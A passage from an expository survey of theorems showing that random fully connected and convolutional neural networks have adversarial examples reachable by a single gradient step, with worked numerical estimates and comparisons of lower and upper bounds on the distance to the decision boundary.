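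To prove that the gradient is stable, one has to control its change for every shift $\delta$ up to some length $R$ and in every direction $v$. For a single pair $(v,\delta)$, with a smooth activation, the change is of order $R/d$. The proof extends this to all pairs by covering them with a finite grid of spacing $\varepsilon$. About $(10R/\varepsilon)^{2d}$ grid points are enough, and requiring the bound at all of them raises it to order

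$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{d}} .$$

Between grid points, the proof uses a crude estimate that ignores cancellation from the neurons' random signs. Without that cancellation, the gradient could change by as much as $R\sqrt{m}$ per unit of distance. A grid spacing of $\varepsilon = 1/m$ compensates, but it puts $\ln m$ into the bound at the grid points. The bound is then useful only if $\ln m$ is much smaller than $d$, which is why the theorem excludes exponentially wide networks. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a better argument could remove this width limit for smooth activations. Montanari and Wu later removed it for a general class of activations by proving linearity only along the gradient.

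The ReLU needs a different argument between grid points. A given neuron switches within $\varepsilon$ of a given point with probability about $2\varepsilon$. On a grid with spacing of about $1/m^4$, switches are rare enough that, with high probability, no grid point has more than $4d$ neurons switching near it. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Even for the worst choice of $4d$ neurons, these changes add up to at most order $\sqrt{(d/m)\ln m}$. For this to be small, $m$ has to be larger than $d$ by a logarithmic factor, which is where the preprint's lower limit on width comes from.

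For narrower networks, the conference version refines Daniely and Schacham's method of counting how many neurons can switch anywhere in the ball. If $m$ is at most $d$, a shift of length $R$ moves the vector of neuron inputs by at most about $2R$. At most $(2R/b)^2$ neurons with inputs larger than $b$ in absolute value can then switch, and only about $0.8\,bm$ neurons have smaller inputs. With $b = m^{-1/3}$ and $R$ fixed, at most order $m^{2/3}$ neurons can switch, a vanishing share of the layer. The arguments for wide and narrow networks both apply for $m$ between $d\ln^2 d$ and $d\ln^3 d$, so together they cover the whole range of widths.

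### A ReLU network at 784 dimensions

For an MNIST-sized input, $d = 784$ and $\|x\|_2 = 28$. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, the gradient has length about $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, and the first-order distance is $|Z|$, with a median of 0.67, the same as for the linear classifier.

A step of this length is almost perpendicular to $x$, so it turns the input by an angle of about 0.67/28 = 0.024 radians. A neuron switches if the hyperplane $w_i\cdot y = 0$ passes between the old input and the new one. For a random hyperplane through the origin, the probability is the angle divided by $\pi$, or about 0.76%. In a hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, about 76 switch.

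Each switched neuron adds or removes a vector of length about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the gradient, with a random sign. The squared length of the total change is therefore about the share of neurons that switched, 0.0076. The length of the change is 0.087, which is 12% of the gradient's length of 0.71.

By the lemma, the output's change over the step is within 12% of the predicted change. The actual error is much smaller because most of the change in the gradient is perpendicular to the step, and the component of that change along the step is below 1% of the gradient's length. So for a typical input, the distance along the gradient is very close to $|Z|$ even at 784 dimensions, where the theorem's constants give no guarantee.

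These estimates treat the direction of the step as independent of the weights. The two are not exactly independent, since the gradient is a sum of weight vectors, but each neuron in a wide network contributes only a small part of it. The estimates also don't apply to the worst direction in the ball, which the covering argument has to control.

### One direction for every input

For the ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't need the gradient at $x$. A step along

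$$u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,w_i$$

also works, and $u$ depends only on the weights. The same direction therefore serves for every input.

The reason is that $\max(0,t) = \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12|t|$. Substituting this into the network splits it into a linear function and an even one:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\,u\cdot x + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,|w_i\cdot x| .$$

The linear part has the same gradient, $u/2$, at every input. The gradient of the even part varies between inputs, but it also has length about 1/2 and is nearly perpendicular to $u$. So $f$ has a slope of about 1/2 along $u$, compared with 0.71 along its own gradient. An attacker who uses $u$ therefore has to move the input about 1.4 times as far, a median distance of 0.95 instead of 0.67. A distance of 0.95 is 3.4% of the input's length at $d$ = 784 and 0.25% at $d$ = 150,528.

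The attacker still needs to know the current label, because flipping a positive output requires a step along $-u$ and flipping a negative one requires a step along $+u$. A fixed perturbation can therefore move most inputs of one class across the boundary, but it pushes inputs of the other class further from it.

Researchers attacking trained networks in practice had already found "universal" perturbations, which work on many images and often on several networks. The direction $u$ explains why a perturbation works on many images, but not why it works on several networks. Redrawing the weights gives a new $u$ nearly perpendicular to the old one, so a perturbation built for one random network doesn't transfer to another.

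*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step adversarial perturbations when each is given the label of its input. The theorem covers random two-layer networks and networks whose weights have moved only a little during training. The shared direction helps explain this result. In the ReLU case, a perturbation's component along $u$ is negative if the perturbation lowers the output and positive if it raises it. The hyperplane perpendicular to $u$ therefore separates the perturbations by label, even though the inputs themselves may not be linearly separable.

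### Experiments with up to six hidden layers

To test the theorem, Bubeck and colleagues drew random inputs of norm $\sqrt{d}$ and looked for the shortest move along the gradient line that changed the sign of the network's output. Using random inputs is no real restriction, because the networks are rotationally symmetric. For each setting they used 100 networks and 100 inputs per network. They capped the step size, the number that multiplies the gradient, at 20. With one hidden layer, the search succeeded in all cases once $d$ and $m$ were both above 50. Neither the average step size nor the length of the gradient changed much with $d$ or $m$.

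Networks with two to six hidden layers of equal width behaved the same way, but they needed larger $d$ and $m$ before every search succeeded. This supports Daniely and Schacham's conjecture that layers don't have to get narrower with depth.

The need for higher dimension is expected, because each hidden layer adds its own neurons that switch during a step. In an infinitely wide network, the gradients before and after the step have a correlation of about $(1-\theta/\pi)^L$, where $\theta$ is the angle of the step and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For a step of length 0.67 in a direction independent of the weights, the relative change of the gradient is as follows.

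| Hidden layers | $d$ = 784 | $d$ = 3,072 | $d$ = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 | 30% | 21% | 8% |
| 50 | 78% | 58% | 23% |

The last row allows for the angle shrinking slightly from layer to layer. The lemma still guarantees that such a step has roughly its intended effect with six layers, but it gives almost no information with 50 layers at $d$ = 784.

Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues. That description is fair for random two-layer networks, since the proof establishes near-linearity. But Bubeck and colleagues also point out that training can make a network resist single-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had obtained some robustness to these attacks by training on adversarial examples, and Madry and colleagues then showed that multi-step attacks still succeeded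 against such networks. Those networks have nearby decision boundaries that one gradient step doesn't reach, a combination that doesn't arise in the theory of random two-layer networks.

### Deeper networks and the narrowest layer

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a single gradient step also suffices in ReLU networks with any fixed number $\ell$ of hidden layers. Let $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest of the hidden widths and the input dimension. The theorem requires

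$$n_{\min} \ge c_1\,(\ln n_{\max})^{c_2}\,\ln(1/\gamma),$$

and it guarantees a change of sign within a relative distance of

$$c_3\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{d}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Layers can grow, shrink or alternate. If, for example, the hidden widths are $d^2$, $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$, the condition holds once $d$ is large enough.

In the proof, $c_2$ is $240\ell$, where $\ell$ is the depth, and $c_3$ grows exponentially with $\ell$. With a single hidden layer as wide as the input, and the unspecified constant in $c_1$ set to one, the width would have to exceed $10^{780}$, which is far too large for practical use.

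At a fixed input, the gradient has the same distribution as if a fair coin toss decided whether each neuron is active, because the next layer's weights have random signs. The gradient therefore behaves like a product of independent random matrices with about half of the neurons in each layer deleted at random. Its direction is uniform on the sphere, and its norm is above $2^{-(\ell+1)}$ with high probability.

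The difficult part is to show that the gradient stays nearly the same in a ball around $x$. As before, let $W_j^x$ be the weight matrix $W_j$ without the columns of neurons that are inactive at $x$, and let $t = \ell+1$ be the number of matrices. Replacing the activation pattern of $x$ with that of a nearby point $y$, one layer at a time, gives

$$\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{t} W_t^x\cdots W_{j+1}^x\,\big(W_j^x-W_j^y\big)\,W_{j-1}^y\cdots W_1^y .$$

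Each term involves the switching neurons of only one hidden layer. The matrices to the left of the bracket use the pattern at the fixed point $x$, so their product is a vector with a uniformly random direction. The matrices to the right depend on $y$, and the proof has to control them for all $y$ in the ball at once.

The narrowest layer matters here because later layers cannot restore the dimensions it removes. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, a first hidden layer of 100 neurons and a second of 5,000. The ball around $x$ has 3,072 dimensions, but its image has at most 100 in either hidden layer. A grid that covers the image therefore needs far fewer points than one that covers the ball. Bartlett and colleagues start a new grid whenever a layer is narrower than everything before it. They call these bottleneck layers and analyse the segments between them separately.

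A bottleneck also makes the network more sensitive. In the same example, a step of length one is 1.8% of the input's length. The vector of 100 inputs to the first hidden layer has a typical length of 10, and the step can move it by up to about 1.2, or 12%. The proof therefore establishes near-linearity in a ball of radius $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ divided by powers of logarithms, instead of nearly $\sqrt{d}$. The boundary is still at a distance of order one from $x$, so it lies inside the ball as long as the narrowest layer is wide enough.

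Within a segment, the proof reuses the two-layer arguments. If a layer is not much wider than the preceding bottleneck, only a small share of its neurons can switch, as in Daniely and Schacham's proof. If it is much wider, the proof uses a version of the covering argument for wide two-layer networks. The gradient therefore changes by a vanishing amount across the ball, so a random ReLU network of constant depth is locally almost the same as a random linear function.

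### Very deep networks can be nearly constant

The same paper shows that a theorem of this kind cannot hold at every depth. Take a ReLU network with at least $d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same width $k$, where $k$ lies between $(\ell d)^{20}$ and $e^{\sqrt{\ell}}$. With probability at least 0.9, every two inputs $x$ and $y$ on the unit sphere satisfy

$$\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{|f(x)|} \le C\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{d}} .$$

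For large $d$, the right side is below one, so the output has the same sign everywhere on the sphere. The output of a ReLU network without biases scales with its input, so it has this sign everywhere except at the origin. The decision boundary is therefore the origin alone, and the relative distance to it is exactly one for every input.

This happens because every ReLU layer raises the correlation between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.60 after three hidden layers, 0.87 after ten and more than 0.99 after a hundred. In half of all infinitely wide networks with ten hidden layers, the rarer label covers less than 4% of a high-dimensional sphere.

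A very deep network can be nearly constant and still satisfy the lemma that the first-order distance $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ has a median of about 0.67 at any depth. The network is steep over extremely short distances, but its gradient changes direction so quickly that the slopes never add up to a large change in the output. There is therefore no boundary nearby, despite the short first-order distance. Of the three facts behind near-linearity, only the stability of the gradient fails.

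At $d$ = 784, the theorem requires about 480 million layers, each with more than $10^{231}$ neurons. A rough calculation for infinitely wide networks suggests that the effect appears with far fewer layers. After $L$ hidden layers, the outputs at any two inputs of equal length typically differ by at most about $3\pi/L$ times the standard deviation of the output. The largest difference over the whole sphere is greater by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Sign changes should therefore become rare once the number of layers is well above $\sqrt{d}$, which at $d$ = 784 probably means several hundred layers.

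The claim that random networks are vulnerable therefore needs a condition on depth, at least for the ReLU. It holds when the number of layers is fixed and the dimension grows. The very deep networks are robust only because their output barely depends on the direction of the input, which would make them useless as classifiers, so they are not evidence that depth produces useful robustness. For odd activations, however, Daniely's theorem shows that random networks are vulnerable at any depth.

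Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity declines between constant depth and $d^3$ layers. Many practical networks have dozens of layers or more. At those depths, the guarantee for constant depth is very weak and the theorem about constant functions doesn't yet apply.

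## Networks of any width and Gaussian processes

The gradient-step theorems of Bubeck and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues do not cover networks whose width is exponential in the input dimension $d$. Bubeck and colleagues called this case open and expected it to be close to the Gaussian-process limit. Montanari and Wu found the restriction puzzling, because it left open the possibility that widening a network might make it more robust while hardly changing how well it generalises. Two-layer networks linearised around their initial weights generalise about as well as the infinite-width kernel once they have more parameters than training samples. The theorems also did not match the lower bound of De Palma and colleagues, which covers only infinitely wide networks. Montanari and Wu's 2022 theorems have no upper limit on width.

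### The theorem for two layers

The network is $f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ with the usual Gaussian weights, and the fixed input $x$ has norm $\sqrt d$. The attacker moves to

$$x' = x - s_d\,\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $s_d$ is a step size. The activation $\sigma$ must be continuous, not constant, and differentiable almost everywhere. Its slope must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. Theorem 2.1 then has two parts.

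1. For some constant $C$ that depends only on $\sigma$, and for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

$$\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \le \frac{C s_d}{\sqrt d}\left(1+\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\sqrt d}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\gamma}}\right).$$

2. Let $\xi_d$ be any increasing sequence that goes to infinity, however slowly. There are step sizes $s_d \le \xi_d$ such that, as $m$ and $d$ go to infinity, the relative length of the step goes to zero and the probability that the label changes goes to one.

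The theorem puts no condition on how fast $m$ grows compared with $d$. The sequence could be $\ln\ln d$, for example, which is only 2.5 at $d$ = 150,528. The width does have to go to infinity, although Daniely and Mehalel describe the theorem as removing any assumption on the width. In a ReLU network with four hidden neurons, all four output weights have the same sign in one draw out of eight, and then the output never changes sign.

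The class of activations is much larger than in the earlier theorems. It includes $t^3$, for instance, whose slope is unbounded. (Taken literally, the conditions also admit the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 with zero slope almost everywhere. The gradient would then be zero and the attack would fail, so the theorem needs the local Lipschitz condition that the paper's abstract mentions.)

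The step size has to grow because any fixed step fails for some networks. For a fixed step length $r$, the proof shows that the success probability tends to

$$P\left(|Z| < r\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)^2]}}\right),$$

where $X$ and $Z$ are standard Gaussians. For the ReLU the square root is one, so a length of 1.64 succeeds in 90% of networks and a length of 3.29 in 99.9%. At $d$ = 3,072, these are 3% and 6% of the input's length.

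The same formula gives the median distance along the gradient for other activations. It is 0.62 for tanh, slightly less than the linear classifier's 0.67, and 1.73 for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The logistic distance is larger because the function has a mean of 1/2, which adds the same random constant to the output at every input and makes one label more common. Subtracting 1/2 from the activation reduces the distance to 0.66. The distance is no greater than in the linear case whenever $\sigma(X)$ has mean zero, by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, $\mathrm{Var}\,\sigma(X) \le \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X)^2]$.

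Theorem 2.1 doesn't specify how large $d$ must be for a given success probability. For Lipschitz activations, Montanari and Wu prove a version with explicit probabilities, in which the failure probability includes constant multiples of $d^{-1/4}$ and $m^{-1/4}$. The factor $d^{-1/4}$ is 0.13 at $d$ = 3,072 and 0.05 at $d$ = 150,528, but the constants are unspecified. The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues covers only networks of moderate width, but its guarantee is much stronger, because it allows failure probabilities that are exponentially small in $\sqrt d$.

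### Gaussian conditioning

The earlier proofs show that the gradient is stable in a whole ball around $x$, which requires a covering argument whose grid gets finer as the network gets wider. A gradient attack follows only one line, so Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along that line. This is difficult because the line depends on the same random weights as the function.

Let $W$ be the matrix with rows $w_i$, and let $g = Wx$ be the vector of inputs to the hidden neurons. With $P = I - xx^\top/d$, the projection onto directions perpendicular to $x$, the weight matrix splits into

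$$W = \frac{1}{d}\,g\,x^\top + WP .$$

The input $x$ determines the hidden layer only through $g$. Perpendicular components of a Gaussian vector are independent, so $WP$ is independent of $g$. Knowing the activity of every hidden neuron at $x$ therefore does not change the distribution of $WP$.

The gradient is $\sum_i a_i\sigma'(g_i)\,w_i$, and the slopes in it depend only on $g$. Substituting the split gives

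$$\nabla f(x) = \alpha_\parallel\,x + \alpha_\perp\,Pz,$$

$$\alpha_\parallel = \frac1d\sum_i a_i g_i\,\sigma'(g_i), \qquad \alpha_\perp^2 = \frac1d\sum_i a_i^2\,\sigma'(g_i)^2,$$

where $z$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussians, independent of $g$. This is exact at any width. The sum in $\alpha_\parallel$ is of order one, so the part of the gradient along $x$ has length of order $1/\sqrt d$. The perpendicular part has length of about $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X)^2]}$, and its direction is uniformly random among those perpendicular to $x$.

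Bubeck and colleagues had used this split to bound the gradient's length at $x$. Montanari and Wu extend it to the output at $x'$. Suppose $f(x)$ is positive. Neuron $i$ now receives $g_i - s_d\,w_i\cdot\nabla f(x)$, in which the weights appear twice, because the gradient is itself a combination of the rows of $W$. They therefore condition a second time, on the combination of rows that forms the gradient, and replace what is left of $W$ with an independent copy. The new input to neuron $i$ becomes

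$$g_i' = (1-\mu)\,g_i - \beta\,a_i\,\sigma'(g_i) - \nu\,u_i ,$$

where the $u_i$ are new independent standard Gaussians. The coefficient $\mu$ is of order $s_d/d$, $\beta$ is close to $s_d$, and $\nu$ is about the step length divided by $\sqrt d$.

In a ReLU network with a million hidden neurons and $d$ = 3,072, the noise term $\nu u_i$ in a step of length one typically shifts a neuron's input by 0.018, while the term with $\beta$ shifts an active neuron's input by only about 0.0014. But the noise shifts have random signs, so together they change the output by only about 0.013. The shifts from the $\beta$ term each have the opposite sign to the neuron's output weight, so they all lower the output. Together they reduce it by about 0.71, which is more than the median absolute output of 0.48.

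This calculation treats $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\nu$ as constants, although they depend on all the neurons. An ordinary central limit theorem therefore does not apply to the sum over neurons. Montanari and Wu use a uniform central limit theorem, which controls the sum's fluctuations for all small values of the three coefficients at once. Covering a three-dimensional cube takes the place of covering a ball in $d$ dimensions, so the width no longer has to be small compared with $e^d$. The result is

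$$f(x') = f(x) - s_d\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X)^2] + \text{an error that tends to zero},$$

for any fixed step size. A large enough step size makes the success probability as close to one as desired, and letting the step size grow slowly with $d$ gives the theorem.

### Several hidden layers

The multi-layer theorem covers fully connected networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and the usual Gaussian weights. Every width must go to infinity with $d$, but the widths need not be related, so one hidden layer could have $e^{d}$ neurons and the next only $\ln\ln d$. Different layers can use different activations, as long as each satisfies the same conditions as before. Again, there is a sequence of step sizes, growing as slowly as one likes, for which the step's relative length goes to zero and the success probability goes to one.

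The proof goes through the network layer by layer. In each layer, the neurons' inputs at $x'$ are their inputs at $x$, slightly shrunk, plus a shift along the gradient with respect to those inputs and fresh independent noise. The proof has to condition again at each layer, because the layer's weight matrix has already been used to compute both the output and the gradient. The shift along the gradient has to persist through every layer, and the proof shows that it does if the first step is large enough.

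The theorem has no explicit success probability, and its bound on the step's length gets worse with depth. The bound contains the factor $(1+\sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)})^{l-1}$, where $l$ is the number of hidden layers. At $\gamma = 0.1$ and $l = 6$, this factor is about 100, while $\sqrt d$ is about 55 at $d = 3{,}072$. The gradient of a random ReLU network gets shorter with depth, so the factor's growth is a weakness of the bound.

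Some limit on depth is still necessary for the ReLU, because the deep networks of Bartlett and colleagues are nearly constant. But Montanari and Wu point out that isoperimetry applies at any depth if both labels cover a fixed share of the sphere, so most inputs are then close to a point with the other label. It is unclear whether one gradient step would reach such a point, since the function can get rougher as layers are added. Very deep networks with odd activations may therefore have adversarial examples that single-step attacks miss.

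### The Gaussian process as the simplest case

Montanari and Wu state that their results also apply to Gaussian processes. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, this follows directly from the kernel alone.

Suppose the output at $x$ is $u > 0$, and let $G$ be the gradient's component perpendicular to $x$. The component along $x$ is too small to matter. The attacker moves a distance $r$ against $G$, to $y = x - rG/\|G\|_2$. Conditioning on the output and gradient at $x$ fixes $y$. Because the outputs and gradients of a Gaussian process are jointly Gaussian, $f(y)$ is then Gaussian too, and the kernel determines its mean and variance.

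The kernel is

$$K(x,y) = \frac{\|x\|_2\|y\|_2}{2\pi d}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $y$. For this step, $\tan\theta = r/\sqrt d$. Predicting $f(y)$ from $u$ and $G$ uses the covariance of $f(y)$ with $f(x)$, which is $K(x,y)$, and its covariance with the slope along $G$, which is the derivative of $K(x,y)$ with respect to $x$ in that direction. The other slopes perpendicular to $x$ are uncorrelated with $f(y)$, and the slope along $x$ is just $u/\sqrt d$. The result is

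$$\text{mean} = u\left(1+\frac{\tan\theta-\theta}{\pi}\right) - r\,\|G\|_2\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right), \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{2\theta^3}{3\pi}.$$

As $d$ grows with $r$ fixed, $\theta$ goes to zero. The mean approaches $u - r\|G\|_2$, the value for a linear function, and the standard deviation goes to zero as $d^{-3/4}$. The mean turns negative once $r$ exceeds about $u/\|G\|_2$. In high dimension, $\|G\|_2$ is close to $\sqrt{1/2}$ and $u$ is distributed as $|Z|/\sqrt2$, so the step succeeds with probability close to $P(|Z|<r)$.

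At $d$ = 3,072, the angle for a step of length one is 0.018 radians, the bracket after $\|G\|_2$ is 0.994, and the standard deviation is 0.0011. For a median output of 0.48, the mean after the step is −0.23, about 200 standard deviations below zero. Whether the step succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on the output at $x$.

Bubeck and colleagues note that if the activation is a Hermite polynomial, the infinite-width network is a spherical spin glass, a well-studied random function from physics, and that earlier work had described the same landscape for such functions.

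### Bounds from both sides

De Palma and colleagues prove that the decision boundary of an infinitely wide ReLU network is at an $\ell_2$ distance of at least order one from $x$, up to logarithms. The gradient step shows that the boundary is also within any slowly growing distance $\xi_d$ of $x$. Together, these bounds imply that the relative $\ell_2$ distance for fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth is of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic or slowly growing factors.

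The formula for the gradient also extends the upper bound to the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The gradient's entries are nearly independent Gaussians, so a step of $\ell_2$ length $\xi_d$ along the gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of about $0.8\,\xi_d\sqrt d$ and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about $\xi_d\sqrt{2\ln d/d}$. If the input's coordinates are of comparable size, these match the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors and a factor of $\xi_d$.

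With one hidden layer, the constants agree as well. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which compares the maxima of two Gaussian processes, bounds the expected maximum difference between $f(y)$ and its linear prediction from $x$ by about $0.8\,r^{3/2}/d^{1/4}$ over the ball of radius $r$. At $r = 1$, this bound is 0.11 for $d$ = 3,072 and 0.04 for $d$ = 150,528. So no step within the ball changes $f$ much more than a step along the gradient can, and in the limit the boundary distance is $|Z|$, as for the linear classifier.

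Bartlett and colleagues prove that the network is nearly linear in a whole ball around $x$. This also gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary at finite width. The output can't fall much faster in any direction than it does along the gradient at $x$, so the boundary is at least about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ away. Montanari and Wu's theorem doesn't imply this bound, because it controls the function along only one line.

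| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU, infinite width, fixed depth | De Palma and colleagues | Montanari and Wu |
| Fully connected ReLU, fixed depth, narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | follows from the proof of Bartlett and colleagues | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Fully connected, fixed depth, general activation, arbitrary growing widths | none in general | Montanari and Wu |
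| Convolutional ReLU, infinite width, limited pooling | De Palma and colleagues | none at this rate with few channels |
| Fully connected ReLU, infinite width, depth far above $d$ | De Palma and colleagues | false |

Dirksen and colleagues also give a lower bound for wide fully connected ReLU networks. They extend it to networks with random biases, but the bound then depends more strongly on depth. De Palma and colleagues say that their results extend easily to activations other than the ReLU. A bounded activation such as tanh violates their variance condition for very large inputs, because its output stops growing with the input, but the proof for a ball uses that condition only at $x$ itself.

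Daniely and Mehalel partly filled the gap for convolutional networks in 2026, with an upper bound for smooth activations.

### The scale of the input

Montanari and Wu assume that $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt d$, but they note that the proof barely changes if the norm is between two fixed multiples of $\sqrt d$. Outside that range, the result can change for activations other than the ReLU, because the norm determines which part of the activation function the neurons' inputs fall in.

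The paper gives the shifted ReLU, $\max(0,t-1)$, as an example. If $\|x\|_2$ is one fifth of $\sqrt d$, a neuron's input has a standard deviation of 0.2, and only about one neuron in 3.5 million is active. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons then outputs exactly zero in 99.7% of random draws of the weights. The gradient is also zero in those draws, so an attacker has no direction to follow.

Their conclusion that small perturbations leave the output unchanged holds for perturbations shorter than about one. Each weight vector has a length of about one, so a slightly longer perturbation along one of them raises that neuron's input above the threshold. At $d$ = 150,528, an input of length 20 is only a twentieth of $\sqrt d$, and a perturbation of length one is 5% of the input's length.

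The example also depends on the width. In the infinite-width limit, some neurons are active at any scale, and the output is tiny but not zero. The distance depends only on the ratio of the output to the gradient. The median relative distance in this limit, at $d$ = 3,072, is as follows.

| $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ | Share of neurons active | Median relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 0.3% |
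| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.0% |

Small inputs are therefore relatively closer to the boundary in an infinitely wide network, while a network of ordinary width gives them no label. Tanh reverses the effect of scale. Small inputs stay in its nearly linear range, so their relative distance is $0.67/\sqrt d$, the same as for a linear classifier. At ten times the standard scale, most neurons saturate and the relative distance falls to about $0.28/\sqrt d$.

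## Convolutional networks: a single step at the optimal distance

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel extended the $1/\sqrt d$ upper bound to random convolutional networks with many channels and a smooth activation. Daniely's 2025 rotation argument also covers convolutional networks, but the distance it gives depends mainly on the number of channels, and it gives no way to find the perturbation. In the new theorem, a single gradient step finds it.

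### Why weight sharing breaks the earlier proofs

A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so it is equivalent to a very large matrix with few independent entries. For a 32 by 32 grid with 64 channels before and after the layer, and 3 by 3 filters, the matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. That is about 4.3 billion entries, but the layer has only 36,864 weights. Each weight appears 1,024 times, and the remaining entries are zero.

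Bartlett and colleagues use grids with exponentially many points. This works because the probability that a matrix with independent entries stretches a given direction by an abnormal amount is exponentially small in its number of rows. If the input to the convolutional layer is the same at every position, the output is also the same at every position, so its length depends on 64 independent Gaussian variables rather than 65,536. The probability of an abnormal stretch is then exponentially small only in 64, and this probability is far too large for a grid in 65,536 dimensions.

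The conditioning argument of Montanari and Wu fails for a different reason. It replaces the part of the weights that a layer's output at $x$ leaves undetermined, but a convolutional layer's output may determine all of its weights. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and the layer applies it to 1,024 patches of a 32 by 32 image. The results on any 27 linearly independent patches determine the filter.

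### The network and its assumptions

Let $n$ be the number of positions and $c_\ell$ the number of channels after layer $\ell$. The input has $c_0$ channels, so $d = n c_0$. Before the activation, a convolutional layer computes

$$(\Lambda x)(g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} W_i\,x(g+g_i),$$

where $x(g)$ is the vector of channel values at position $g$. The offsets $g_1,\dots,g_k$ specify which neighbours the layer reads. For a 3 by 3 filter there are nine of them. Each $W_i$ is a $c_\ell \times c_{\ell-1}$ matrix of independent Gaussians with variance $1/c_{\ell-1}$, and together with the factor $1/\sqrt k$ this gives the usual variance of one over the fan-in.

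The positions form a finite abelian group, so shifts can be combined in any order and never lead outside the set. The pixel positions of an image form such a group if the image's right edge is joined to its left and its top to its bottom. After $t$ convolutional layers, a fully connected layer maps all $N = n c_t$ remaining values to one number. The network has no pooling layers. Pooling could weaken the lower bound of De Palma and colleagues.

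Daniely and Mehalel make the following assumptions:

- The depth $t$ is constant, and the number of positions is large enough.
- The activation $\sigma$ is twice continuously differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives, and $\sigma(0)=0$. For some constant $\kappa > 0$ and every $r$, it satisfies $\sigma'(r)^2+\sigma'(-r)^2 \ge 2\kappa^2$.
- The number of channels falls by at least a constant factor from each layer to the next. The smallest number is at least a constant times $\ln n$, and the largest is at most $n$.

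The condition on slopes allows an activation to be flat on one side of zero but not on both. The shifted softplus $\ln(1+e^r)-\ln 2$, a smooth variant of the ReLU, satisfies it with $\kappa = 1/2$. Tanh flattens out on both sides, so it fails the condition, but Daniely's rotation argument covers tanh. The ReLU itself has no second derivative at zero.

Daniely and Mehalel prove that, for a fixed input $x$ with coordinates between −1 and 1, one gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95 over the weights. The bound on the length depends on the depth and the activation but not on $d$. If most coordinates are bounded away from zero, $\|x\|_2$ is of order $\sqrt d$ and the relative distance is of order $1/\sqrt d$.

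For an image that is zero almost everywhere, a step of bounded length could be as long as the image itself. This gap comes from how the proof bounds the output. It follows the largest mean square of any single neuron, which depends on the brightest pixel. Adding up the mean squares over all positions instead gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] \le s^{2t}\,\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{d},$$

where $s$ is the largest slope of the activation. With this bound, the rest of the proof gives a relative distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ for sparse images as well.

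### From a bounded output to a change of sign

The proof follows the same outline as the one for fully connected networks. It shows that the output is not too large, the gradient is not too small, and the gradient hardly changes near the input.

Weight sharing does not complicate the bound on the output. Given the previous layer, each neuron's input is still a sum of independent Gaussian terms, and its mean square is at most the largest mean square in that layer. By Markov's inequality, $|f(x)|$ is at most $10s^t$ with probability 0.99.

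The gradient is $J^\top u$, where $u$ is the vector of final weights and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the convolutional part. Daniely and Mehalel first show that a layer doesn't shrink a fixed direction $v$ too much. A filter and its negative are equally likely, so each neuron has a slope of size at least $\kappa$ with probability at least one half. The filters of different output channels are independent, so with $c_\ell$ channels, enough neurons at any one position have such a slope except with probability $e^{-0.005c_\ell}$. This must hold at all $n$ positions, which is one reason the number of channels has to exceed a multiple of $\ln n$. Summing over positions doesn't weaken the bound, because each position appears in exactly $k$ patches.

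This controls one direction at a time. To extend it to the whole matrix, the proof uses the fact that the sum of the squared entries of $J$ equals the average of $\|Jr\|_2^2$ over random sign vectors $r$. If $J$ preserves enough of the length of most sign vectors, this sum is large, and the gradient for a random $u$ almost always has norm above a constant.

That constant is very small. With one convolutional layer and the softplus, the proof guarantees a gradient norm of at least about 0.0007, so the step could be as long as 29,500. In a linear convolutional network with many channels, the gradient norm is about one, so the median distance for an input of norm $\sqrt d$ is again 0.67.

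The last step is to bound how much the gradient changes when $x$ moves by a bounded distance. The change comes from the neurons' slopes, and three quantities control it:

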